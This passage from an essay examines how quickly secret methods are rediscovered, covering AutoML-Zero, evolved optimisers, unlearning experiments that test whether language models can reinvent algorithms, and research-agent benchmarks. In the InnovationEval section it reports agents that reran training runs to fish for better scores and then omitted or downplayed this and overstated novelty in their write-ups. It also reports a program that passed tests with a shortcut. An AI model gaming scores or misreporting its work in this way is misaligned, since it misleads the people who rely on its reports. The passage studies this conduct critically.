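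Epoch AI gives one reason to think that learning a secret method is only part of the work. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI follow the leaders closely, but they still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. If copying an idea were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

### The lags, and the secrets nobody found again

| Secret | Insiders had it by | Outsiders had it by | Lag | Help the outsiders had |
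|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1974–76 | 4–6 years | None known |
| Williamson's key-exchange method | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years | None known |
| Cocks's version of RSA | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years | The question, in print from 1976 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | A public cipher built to resist it |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1955–68 | 3–16 years | News of the tests, fallout, some spying and hints |
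| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 | July 2021 | About 7 months | Outline of the design |
| o1's training method | Announced September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | Announcement, product, sample outputs |

The lags for the two AI systems are much shorter, but they start when the developer revealed the result, whereas the lags in cryptography start when insiders made the discovery. AI in the 2020s also had far more researchers than cryptography in the 1970s. With so few cases, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from knowing that a solution exists and how much from having more people look for it.

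A bigger problem is that the table can include a secret only if outsiders found it and someone then revealed that insiders had it first. If nobody outside ever finds a method and its owner never reveals it, historians don't know it exists. Other secrets come out before anyone rediscovers them. During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that occurred only once. If 20 of the 100 words in a sample occur just once, the chance that the next word will be new is about 20 percent. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and pre-neural language models later relied on it. Nobody is known to have found it independently before then, so its lag would have been at least 12 years, but how much longer is unknown.

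Undisclosed software flaws are one of the few kinds of secret for which someone has counted both the cases that others rediscovered and the cases they did not. RAND researchers obtained a collection of flaws that their finders had kept secret between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many other people had also found. According to CyberScoop, others had found about 5.7 percent after one year and 40 percent after 14 years. If others had found 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws each year, the total after 14 years would have been 56 percent. We would expect this shortfall if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

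At a constant rate, 40 percent over 14 years is about 3.6 percent a year, not far from the 2.5 percent that Hagstrom's survey suggests for scientific papers. The flaws found within the 14 years would then have been found after six or seven years on average, while the average for the whole collection would be about 27 years. Someone who saw only the flaws found in that period might therefore underestimate how long secrets usually last. The lags in the table could be misleading in the same way.

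Software flaws differ from algorithms because anyone can examine the program that contains the flaw, and many people are paid to look. The rate of rediscovery also depends on how many people look. For flaws in popular software such as web browsers and phone operating systems, estimates reach 15 or 20 percent a year.

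## Automated search that starts from elementary mathematics

People who rediscover an idea have been educated, and historians can rarely establish everything they had heard, whereas a computer search for learning algorithms has only the ingredients its designers supply, which anyone can check. This makes AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers ran in 2019, the closest thing so far to an experiment on lost AI methods. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, gave a computer simple mathematical operations and had it search for complete learning algorithms, including the rule that trains them. Most earlier searches had only rearranged layers that people had already designed, which, as the survey *AutoML* (2019) points out, builds human bias into the results.

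### How AutoML-Zero works

Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and can set starting weights. Predict receives an example, such as the numbers that describe an image, and writes its answer to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The computer alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then scores the program by running Predict alone on new examples.

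The instructions come from a list of 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices (tables of numbers). Real and colleagues based the list on an imagined school curriculum that stops just before calculus, so it includes arithmetic, trigonometry, logarithms, averages and random numbers, but no derivatives or machine learning concepts. Some of the other operations are hard to call school-level, such as the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another.

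The search keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which in the main experiment all start out empty. It then repeats three steps:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Usually, change the copy at random by adding or deleting an instruction, altering one of its inputs or constants, or scrambling a whole function.

The test problems are tiny, so one processor core gets through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A run lasts about five days, typically on 100 to 1,000 processes. The search needs that speed because good programs can be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup>, even for a trivial task. At 2,000 programs a second, 1,000 cores test about 860 billion programs in five days, so random search would find roughly one good program. Evolution does better because it can build on programs that partly work. Two of the researchers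 say in their blog post, *AutoML-Zero* (Real and Liang, 2020), that it can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search.

### An evolved program, line by line

The best-known result is a program that trains a neural network with one hidden layer. Real and colleagues created data with "teacher" networks, which had eight inputs and random weights, and searched for programs that could reproduce the teachers' outputs. With one teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's weights as constants. No single set of constants could reproduce the outputs of many teachers, such as 100, and in that case the search found a program that learned its weights.

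Its Setup function gives both layers small random weights and sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, to 4.1. The table shows the other two functions at work in a network with one input and one hidden unit. The input and the correct answer are both 2, the weights are 0.25 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.05 to keep the numbers manageable.

| Function | Instruction | What it does | Result |
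|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | Multiplies the input by the first weight | 0.5 |
| Predict | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | Replaces a negative total with zero | 0.5 |
| Predict | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | Multiplies by the second weight to get the prediction | 1 |
| Learn | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | Gives 1 if the hidden unit is active and 0 if not | 1 |
| Learn | `s1 = s0 - s1` | Subtracts the prediction from the correct answer | 1 |
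| Learn | `s2 = s1 * s3` | Multiplies the error by the learning rate | 0.05 |
| Learn | `v2 = s2 * v3` | Keeps this correction only for active units | 0.05 |
| Learn | `v3 = v2 * v4` | Sends the correction back through the second weight | 0.1 |
| Learn | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | Multiplies by the input to get the change in the first weight | 0.2 |
| Learn | `m1 = m1 + m0` | Updates the first weight | 0.45 |
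| Learn | `v4 = v2 + v4` | Updates the second weight | 2.05 |

With the new weights the network outputs 1.845, so the error falls from 1 to 0.155. The change in the first weight is exactly what backpropagation would give, and this is the part Rosenblatt and Widrow lacked. The change in the second weight is only approximate. It should be the correction times the hidden unit's output, or 0.025, but the program adds the full 0.05. This still works because an active unit's output is always positive, so the change has the right sign even when its size is wrong.

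Real and colleagues narrowed the search a great deal to get this program. They cut the list of operations to the 14 that such a network needs, and assigned three to Setup, three to Predict and eight to Learn. They also fixed the length of each function, allowing Predict three instructions and Learn nine. For those twelve instructions, there are 3<sup>3</sup> × 8<sup>9</sup>, or about 3.6 billion, possible sequences of operations. The main experiment allowed 58 operations in each function, which would give 58<sup>12</sup> sequences, about 400 billion times as many. The paper's introduction says that this search began with empty programs, but the supplement says that it began with random ones.

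### What emerged from the wider search

The main experiment had far fewer restrictions. It ran on 10,000 processes, started from empty programs and allowed functions of varying length. The task was to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs, or two handwritten digits.

The first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Gradient descent came next, in a faulty version that later programs corrected. The best program at the end combined several techniques that researchers already knew:

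- It adds random noise to the input in one copy and subtracts the same noise in another.
- It multiplies every entry of one copy by every entry of the other, gives each product its own weight and adds up the results. This is called a bilinear model.
- It divides the gradient by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and every step has a similar size.
- It makes its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all the training steps, which classifies examples exactly as their average would.

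This program was right 84.1 percent of the time on full-sized photographs, compared with 82.2 percent for a hand-designed network with one hidden layer and 77.7 percent for a linear model. Adding up the weights helped most, and without it, accuracy on validation data fell by about four points.

But the best program has no hidden layer. Its weights connect directly to the output, so the gradient for each weight is the error times the product of two inputs. In an entry for a prize in evolutionary computing, Real, Liang and colleagues listed six past achievements that the search had matched in its "fairly unbiased" space. The list includes gradient descent but not backpropagation, which the entry mentions elsewhere. The wide search is therefore good evidence that simple operations can lead to gradient descent, but the evidence for backpropagation comes from the narrow search.

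The dropout-like noise came from a third set of experiments, in which the search was given the working network in the table and found known improvements to it. When Real and colleagues supplied only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added random noise to the hidden units, which helps to stop a network from memorising its examples. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did so. When they cut the number of passes through the data, all 30 runs shrank the learning rate during training, compared with 3 of 30 otherwise.

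### How much of the answer was built in

Real and colleagues excluded derivatives, but they included the step function, which is the derivative of the operation that replaces negative totals with zero. This was the most important hint, because the search only had to put the derivative in the right place instead of working it out. The outer product also helped, because it calculates the changes for a whole layer of weights in one instruction.

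The train-then-test loop also supplied ideas that someone who had forgotten machine learning would have to think of first. It separates predicting from learning, reveals the correct answer after each prediction, and keeps the memory from one example to the next. The best program made use of this structure. It swaps in the summed weights at the end of Predict and restores the ordinary ones at the start of Learn. Learn never runs during testing, so the summed weights stay in place for the test predictions, where they are useful.

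The same design also ruled out some discoveries. Programs processed one example at a time, so the search could not find techniques that compare examples within a batch. Programs also had no loops, so the search would have had to evolve each layer of a ten-layer network separately. Backpropagation is so valuable because its general rule passes slopes back through any number of layers, and AutoML-Zero had no compact way to write that rule.

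The experimenters' knowledge also mattered. Their teacher networks guaranteed that a network with one hidden layer was the right answer, and they based the function lengths on known solutions. Afterwards, people removed useless instructions, tested which parts mattered and matched them to techniques in the literature. Someone who had never heard of gradient descent might not have recognised it in the raw code.

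AutoML-Zero's search was more likely to copy programs that scored better, however odd they looked, so nobody had to recognise a promising idea along the way. Rumelhart had no such score when he set backpropagation aside in favour of competitive learning. AutoML-Zero is therefore evidence about whether a method can be derived again, but not about whether people would recognise its value, which was the problem that delayed backpropagation longest.

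In one respect the experiment was harder than the task facing people who had lost machine learning, because they would still have calculus and wouldn't write programs at random. They would also have plenty of computing power, which made a large difference in the experiment. Real and colleagues ran a simplified version that allowed only the operations a neural network needs. The best program beat a plain neural network in none of 100 runs with 10 processes, in 10 percent of runs with 100 processes, and in 53 percent with 1,000 processes.

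### Searches that start with the gradient

The main later searches show how the starting point affects what a search finds. They were given the gradient, so they cannot show whether anyone would find backpropagation again.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a loss function that would teach a program to play simple games. When they started from random formulas and trained on two games, the search found a known method, temporal-difference learning. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimated value of an action and a target, which is the reward the action brought plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 4, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the loss is (5 − 4.6)² = 0.16. When they trained on only one game, the search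 found the same formula without the discount.

A run of this search tested only about 20,000 formulas, while one AutoML-Zero experiment evaluated a trillion programs, according to the prize entry. So few were enough because the designers had supplied most of the method, including a network that estimates values, a second copy of it for calculating targets, the discount, and an operation that picks the largest value. When Co-Reyes and colleagues started the search from the known formula instead, it produced new variants. The simplest adds a tenth of the estimated value to the loss, which discourages overestimates. The researchers noticed that it resembled methods others had recently proposed by hand.

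Several teams have searched for new optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and found Lion, which mixes the current gradient with a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of the result. If the average is −0.2 and the gradient is 0.5, the mix is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13, so the weight moves up by one fixed step. The evolved program computed the sign by dividing a number by the square root of its square, which people recognised as the sign function when they simplified the code.

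Lion was new but closely resembled signSGD, a 2018 optimiser that also uses only signs. The search used many specialised chips for a total of about 3,000 chip-days. Starting from AdamW probably helped a lot. When Chen and colleagues generated more than two million programs at random, even the best was much worse than AdamW.

In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved an optimiser that adds the sign of the gradient to a standard update. The paper describes this as an independent discovery of sign-based updates, but it wasn't independent in any useful sense, because the sign of the gradient was one of seven ingredients the search could use and the starting population included four known optimisers. The search found a new mixture and showed that the sign was useful on three small image tasks, in a single evolutionary run.

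*Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) has the same problem. Its search beat the best tuned standard optimiser in 25 of 30 small tests, using mostly new formulas. But the search's building blocks included the running averages that define those optimisers, and it could select a different formula for each test.

### Learning rules without a formula

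In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), DeepMind researchers instead used a neural network as the learning rule and trained it on toy problems. Training produced an alternative to the usual estimates of value.

The much larger successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. Its learning rule starts with random weights, so at first it changes agents more or less at random. Many agents learn with this rule in different games, and the system repeatedly calculates and applies changes to the rule that should improve their performance. The agents also output predictions with no preassigned meaning. After training, some of these outputs predicted large rewards, and others predicted how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

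The rule that DiscoRL found matched or beat the best hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games that were not used to train it. It is the clearest case of a random start leading to a new and competitive method. But only the rule started out random, and the designers supplied the division into actions and predictions. Gradients adjusted both the agents and the rule, so DiscoRL already depended on backpropagation and could not have rediscovered it.

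Training the first version of DiscoRL took about 34 billion steps of experience across 57 Atari games, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies the same procedure on a small scale. *GREMLIN* used about 225 million steps to train its own rule, again from supplied gradients.

Other recent searches use language models to propose the changes. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search can rewrite the learning rule but not the policy network's design, the optimiser or the training loop. If the language model proposes a known method, it may be reproducing that method from its training data.

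Even when a search like this finds something new, its designers may deserve much of the credit. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate methods of this kind with simple ones on problems about mathematical bounds. Given the same search space, the two kinds did about equally well, and widening the space improved them all. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that the starting program matters too. On a task of rearranging database columns, a search stalled when it started with a program that did no rearranging, and it never found the option of using a different order for each row.

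## Tests on language models kept ignorant of a result

A language model's training text covers nearly every well-known algorithm, so a model that produces one is usually repeating something in that text. To test whether the model could have invented the algorithm, researchers must first keep the answer from it. Some take a finished model and train it to forget the algorithm. Others choose a result that appeared after the model's training data ends, or train a new model on old books and newspapers. The models tested range from small ones that run on a home computer to the most capable on the market, and a model's capability matters as much to the results as the design of the test.

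### Training a model to forget an algorithm

In the reinvention study mentioned at the start, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one that found self-distillation) suppressed 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, in three small open models. Two were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and only one of these reasons at length before it answers. The third, Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights, also reasons at length. The suppression had three parts:

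1. They asked the model about an algorithm with a random made-up name, and it replied that it did not know it. They put the real name into about 3,000 such exchanges and trained the model on them.
2. They asked the model 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm over and over, and applied the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1. A second model rewarded only those answers that were readable and gave nothing away.
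3. Alongside this, they trained the model on about 20,000 of its own ordinary answers about code and mathematics, to preserve its other skills.

In the second part, each question came with the start of a reply, "Okay, I remember it:", so that the model could not earn the reward just by opening with a refusal. Afterwards, on average, 90 to 96 percent of the three models' test answers showed no knowledge of the target algorithm.

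Zhao and colleagues then gave the model a programming problem that the missing algorithm would solve, with a limit on running time that ruled out slower methods. The model could run code and try again for up to 20 rounds. After each failure, another copy of the model explained what had gone wrong. The researchers ran 128 attempts for each algorithm at each of three levels of help and checked the successful programs by hand. The table gives Gemma's success rates, in percent, for 12 of the 20 algorithms.

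| Algorithm | Task | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Shortest binary code for symbols of known frequency | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes from one point in a network | 52 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| Prim | Cheapest links that connect every point | 86 | 3 | 0 | 94 |
| Moore vote | Item that fills more than half of a list | 95 | 0 | 3 | 88 |
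| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finding a word in a text | 89 | 0 | 3 | 86 |
| Manacher | Longest palindrome in a text | 95 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| Stoer–Wagner | Cheapest way to cut a network in two | 93 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Pollard's rho | Factor of a large number | 88 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Hierholzer | Route that uses every link once | 54 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Hungarian | Cheapest assignment of workers to jobs | 82 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
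| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler | Undoing a scrambling step used in compression | 21 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Strassen | Multiplying matrices with less work | 61 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Average of all 20 | | 80 | 35 | 41 | 73 |

None of the three models recovered any of the last nine algorithms without a hint. The Qwen model that reasons at length averaged 30 percent without hints, down from 81 before unlearning, and the other Qwen model averaged 7 percent, down from 38. With general hints, the models recovered five of the nine between them, though mostly at low rates. With step-by-step hints, the two reasoning models recovered all 20 at least once.

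The step-by-step column measures programming more than invention. The step-by-step hint for Strassen's method, for example, contains every formula. Even the general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm gives away the central idea, which is to keep picking the unvisited point nearest the start and updating its neighbours.

The prompts without hints also revealed that a solution existed, because they specified the running time of the algorithm the model was to invent. In Strassen's case, the running time almost gives away the trick. The usual way to multiply two large matrices splits each into four blocks and multiplies blocks eight times. Doubling the size therefore takes eight times the work, so the work grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>. The prompt specified *n* to the power log<sub>2</sub> 7, from which a careful reader could infer that seven multiplications should be enough. The models still failed, although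 finding the seven products is the hard part.

The models sometimes failed to find even simple algorithms. None found the Moore vote unaided, though it takes only a few lines of code. The method keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds 1 when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter is at zero. On the list A, B, A, C, A, it ends with A, which fills three of the five places. One Gemma program passed the automatic tests by checking 64 items chosen by a fixed formula, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because it would fail on a badly arranged list.

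### Whether the models had really forgotten

Some of the successes look like recall. Gemma did better on Dijkstra's problem after unlearning than before, which would be unexpected if the knowledge had gone. It still revealed that it knew the algorithm in about a quarter of test answers. Huffman's algorithm repeatedly merges the two smallest numbers, as does the solution to a common programming exercise about joining ropes at the lowest cost. Unlearning with questions about Huffman codes would probably not remove a model's knowledge of that exercise.

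The failures are also hard to interpret, because the reward in the second step discouraged derivation as well as recall. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judging model had to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly stated the central mechanism, even one that presented it as a fresh derivation. Training may therefore have taught the models to avoid the idea they later had to find. Zhao and colleagues reply that they kept programming tasks out of the unlearning data and that hints restored much of the performance. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that follows a written recipe does not have to produce the idea itself. Their suggestion that the recovery rate is an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent does not hold either, because learned avoidance could lower the rate even though leftover knowledge raises it.

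Unlearning sometimes damaged other abilities too. Gemma scored 82 percent on a mathematics competition before training, but the copy that unlearned the Hungarian algorithm scored 53 percent, and the copy that unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform scored 46 percent. Both algorithms are among the nine that no model recovered. Zhao and colleagues trained only one copy for each pairing of model and algorithm, so some of the zeros may be due to chance in training.

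Zero successes in 128 attempts also does not show that a model is incapable of finding a result. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all 128 about 28 percent of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

The model's failure to reinvent Prim's algorithm is the most puzzling. Prim's works almost exactly like Dijkstra's, which was still in the model, except that it picks the point with the shortest link to the network built so far instead of the shortest total distance from the start. A good student who knew one could probably find the other. The prompts for Dijkstra and Strassen included an instruction not to just adapt existing algorithms, and if the prompt for Prim did too, it discouraged the easiest route to the answer.

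### Blocking the name

In a much lighter intervention, Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and only blocking the model from writing the algorithm's name. When they blocked "Dijkstra", one model wrote "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra", and they eventually blocked 42 word fragments for that model and algorithm. The table gives average success without hints over all 20 algorithms.

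| Model | Weights | Names allowed | Names blocked | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 4 billion | 81% | 58% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 80% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 94% | 76% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 99% | 78% | Not tested |

Blocking the names lowered success by 19 to 39 percent of its original level, although it removed nothing the models had learned. General ability fell much less, by about 4 percentage points on a programming test and 6 on a mathematics test. The models apparently solve many of these problems by naming the right algorithm and then reciting it. For Gemma with 12 billion weights, blocking names lowered success 70 percent as much as unlearning did, so much of the effect of unlearning may come from losing the name rather than the method.

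The two larger models' success rates fell proportionally less. On Stoer–Wagner, both small models' success rates fell to zero when they couldn't use the name, while the larger ones still succeeded in 31 and 69 percent of attempts. Nobody has run the full unlearning test on larger models, and these figures suggest that results from small models are a poor predictor of how larger ones would do.

### InnovationEval and a method the models had never seen

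Owen and Bye avoided the problem of incomplete forgetting by choosing a recent result. In their test, InnovationEval, agents had to match the gain over a strong baseline that Hübotter's team reported in its self-distillation paper. In the October 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15 percent on a stricter one. The first figure doesn't account for Sol's method making training much slower. The second compares scores after similar running times and counts only the part of the method that fell within the task's scope, so it is a fairer measure of whether anyone would want to use the method. Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it already knew, so neither figure shows that it rediscovered part of self-distillation. Fable 5's method did not help.

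Both agents reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If random variation in a score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, without any improvement in the method. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of their methods. A laboratory that used such agents to look for a lost method would therefore have to check every claimed success.

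The runs by models that knew the paper make the first result harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad experiments, much as Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation after misreading his first test. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model matched the published score. Since Fable 5 fell short even with the paper, its original failure doesn't show that it lacked the idea.

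Human researchers look better in this comparison than they should. Two to four teams found on-policy self-distillation in early 2026, but they were a small part of a very large field, and Owen and Bye chose the paper because it had succeeded. Most human teams given the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have found it either. If one such team in a hundred would find it, two equally good agents would both fail 98 percent of the time. The test is good evidence that these agents could not reliably produce a strong new method on demand. Showing that they are worse at it than people would take many more runs and a human control group.

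### Inventing methods or tuning known ones

Other tests from 2026 set agents more open-ended tasks in AI research. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which agents had to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tests 13 models on 45 tasks from across AI development. Its scores are on a very different scale from InnovationEval's, so the two can't be compared directly.

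| Test | Computing budget | Best model | Best score | What 100 percent means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | The gain in the human paper |
| Prime Intellect | Eight GPUs for about nine days | Claude Fable 5 | 82% | The human record |
| Yi and Gosai | Up to 12 GPU-hours per task | GPT-6.2 Astra | 30% | A perfect score, which may be impossible |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps in Prime Intellect's task from 3,290 to 2,726, while the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, but they knew that a better method existed. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The successful techniques all resembled published ones, and almost every model found the same ideas.

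The 18 models arrived at the same ideas, but they had learned from much of the same text, so this is weaker evidence of multiple discovery than the case of Hall and Héroult. The models' agreement shows which ideas are close to the published literature.

The models differed much more in how they judged an idea once they had it. Weaker ones dropped a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run or treated their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models reran tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Difficulty recognizing good ideas therefore limited the models too, even though they had a clear numerical score to guide them.

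Newer models may be moving beyond tuning. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar race to train an image classifier. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added ideas to a stronger starting solution that the other two had been unable to improve. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents write a research paper. Three broke down during implementation or evaluation, and the recurring failures included a bias towards the defaults in the training data.

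The agents in Yi and Gosai's test did worst on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from text. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on those tasks. The scoring scale may partly explain the low scores. Some tasks treat a loss of zero as perfect, which no language model can reach because nobody can predict every next word. On such a scale, an agent that cut a loss of 3.28 to 3.08 would score only 6 percent, though most researchers would consider that a substantial improvement. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 percent over all 45 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, averaged 24.9.

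All of these tasks give the agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. These researchers were hardly neutral judges, since, according to R&D World, they had spent months on the same questions and knew that machines had written the papers. R&D World also reports that a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ran into nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, but this test is closer than the benchmarks to the situation of someone in 1970 wondering how a network of many layers might learn.

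### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest way to keep a model ignorant of a result is to leave the result out of its training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it lives in the past does not reliably work, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text, partly to see whether a model can anticipate later ideas. The table compares three of these models with a small modern model on two sets of school science questions. Most questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

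| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM and made this comparison, tested it for language understanding and for leaks, not for scientific discovery. The historical models are at some disadvantage because the questions use modern language. Even so, a model that does barely better than guessing on school science will not derive relativity, and its failure would not show whether the physics of the day made relativity easy to find.

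The main obstacle is the shortage of old text. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens, and Luo and colleagues trained on it for about 2.6 passes. Talkie had 260 billion tokens, while modern models train on trillions. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up about 0.1 percent.

Keeping such a model ignorant takes a lot of work. Scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue notes and web addresses, and Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove them. Talkie's builders avoided using modern AI systems to read the scans, because these systems can insert present-day facts into old pages. Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, because the usual method uses example answers from modern people or models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an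 example answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

To look for leaks that remained, they collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each one surprised the model. If a model gives a description and its year a probability of *P*, the surprise per byte of text is

−log<sub>2</sub> *P* / (length in bytes).

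A 100-byte description with a probability of 2<sup>−120</sup> therefore scores 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for the historical models on events after their cutoff dates, but stayed fairly flat for a modern model. In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain an event and give its year. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff indicates a leak.

These tests are good at finding widespread leaks but could easily miss a small one that mattered. An average over hundreds of events would hardly change if one modern preface to a reprinted physics book had been left in the training text. Scientific ideas, unlike wars and elections, can also leak through a single formula. Anyone who wanted to credit such a model with a discovery would first have to search its training text for that idea.

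Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of the test. According to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The task is easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that links gravity to acceleration, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry he would need. The language of the training text matters too, because Einstein published in German and TypewriterLM's collection is in English.

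### Stronger models and new mathematics

Stronger models have produced important results that were in no model's training data. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that month. The model built spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

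These results refute any general claim that language models can only recombine what they have memorised. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to make foundational algorithmic innovations. They ran the unlearning test on models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their conclusion may be right about those models, but it does not extend to systems that can settle problems specialists had worked on for decades.

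The mathematical results are weaker evidence on whether a machine would find a lost training method. People had already stated both conjectures precisely and agreed that they mattered, so the systems did not have to choose a question or recognise its importance. A proof checker can also confirm a correct proof with certainty, but a new training method may need days of noisy experiments before anyone can tell whether it works. OpenAI also publishes its successes without a full list of the problems its models failed to solve, so these results, like the historical lists of multiples, show that something can happen but not how often.

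InnovationEval tested strong models available in 2026, but neither of its two ignorant agents was among the newest by the end of the year. Later models are harder to test because their training data is more likely to include the paper reporting the result. Each new generation therefore has to be tested on a new set of recent human results, and better results spread into the next model's training data faster.

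### What the machines' results imply about people

People found all 20 of the algorithms in the unlearning study without a prompt telling them what to look for. The models' failures therefore cannot show that human researchers would be unable to find a lost algorithm again. At most, the failures could help rank algorithms by difficulty, but even that ranking does not match history well. The models almost never recovered Prim's algorithm, which at least three people found independently: Vojtěch Jarník in 1930, Robert Prim in 1957 and Edsger Dijkstra in 1959. David Huffman found his code in 1951 as a student, after his teacher Robert Fano and the mathematician Claude Shannon had settled for a method that was not always optimal. The two reasoning models recovered Huffman's code in at least 94 percent of attempts.

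A success would be more informative, as long as researchers could rule out leaks. If a model with no exposure to a method derived it from older material, that material was enough, and a person with the same knowledge could in principle take the same steps. The result still would not show how many years people would need. Zhao and colleagues could pose the problem to a model 128 times in succession, but nobody did this for the engineers of the 1960s, and Werbos had to spend years persuading people that the problem was worth their time.

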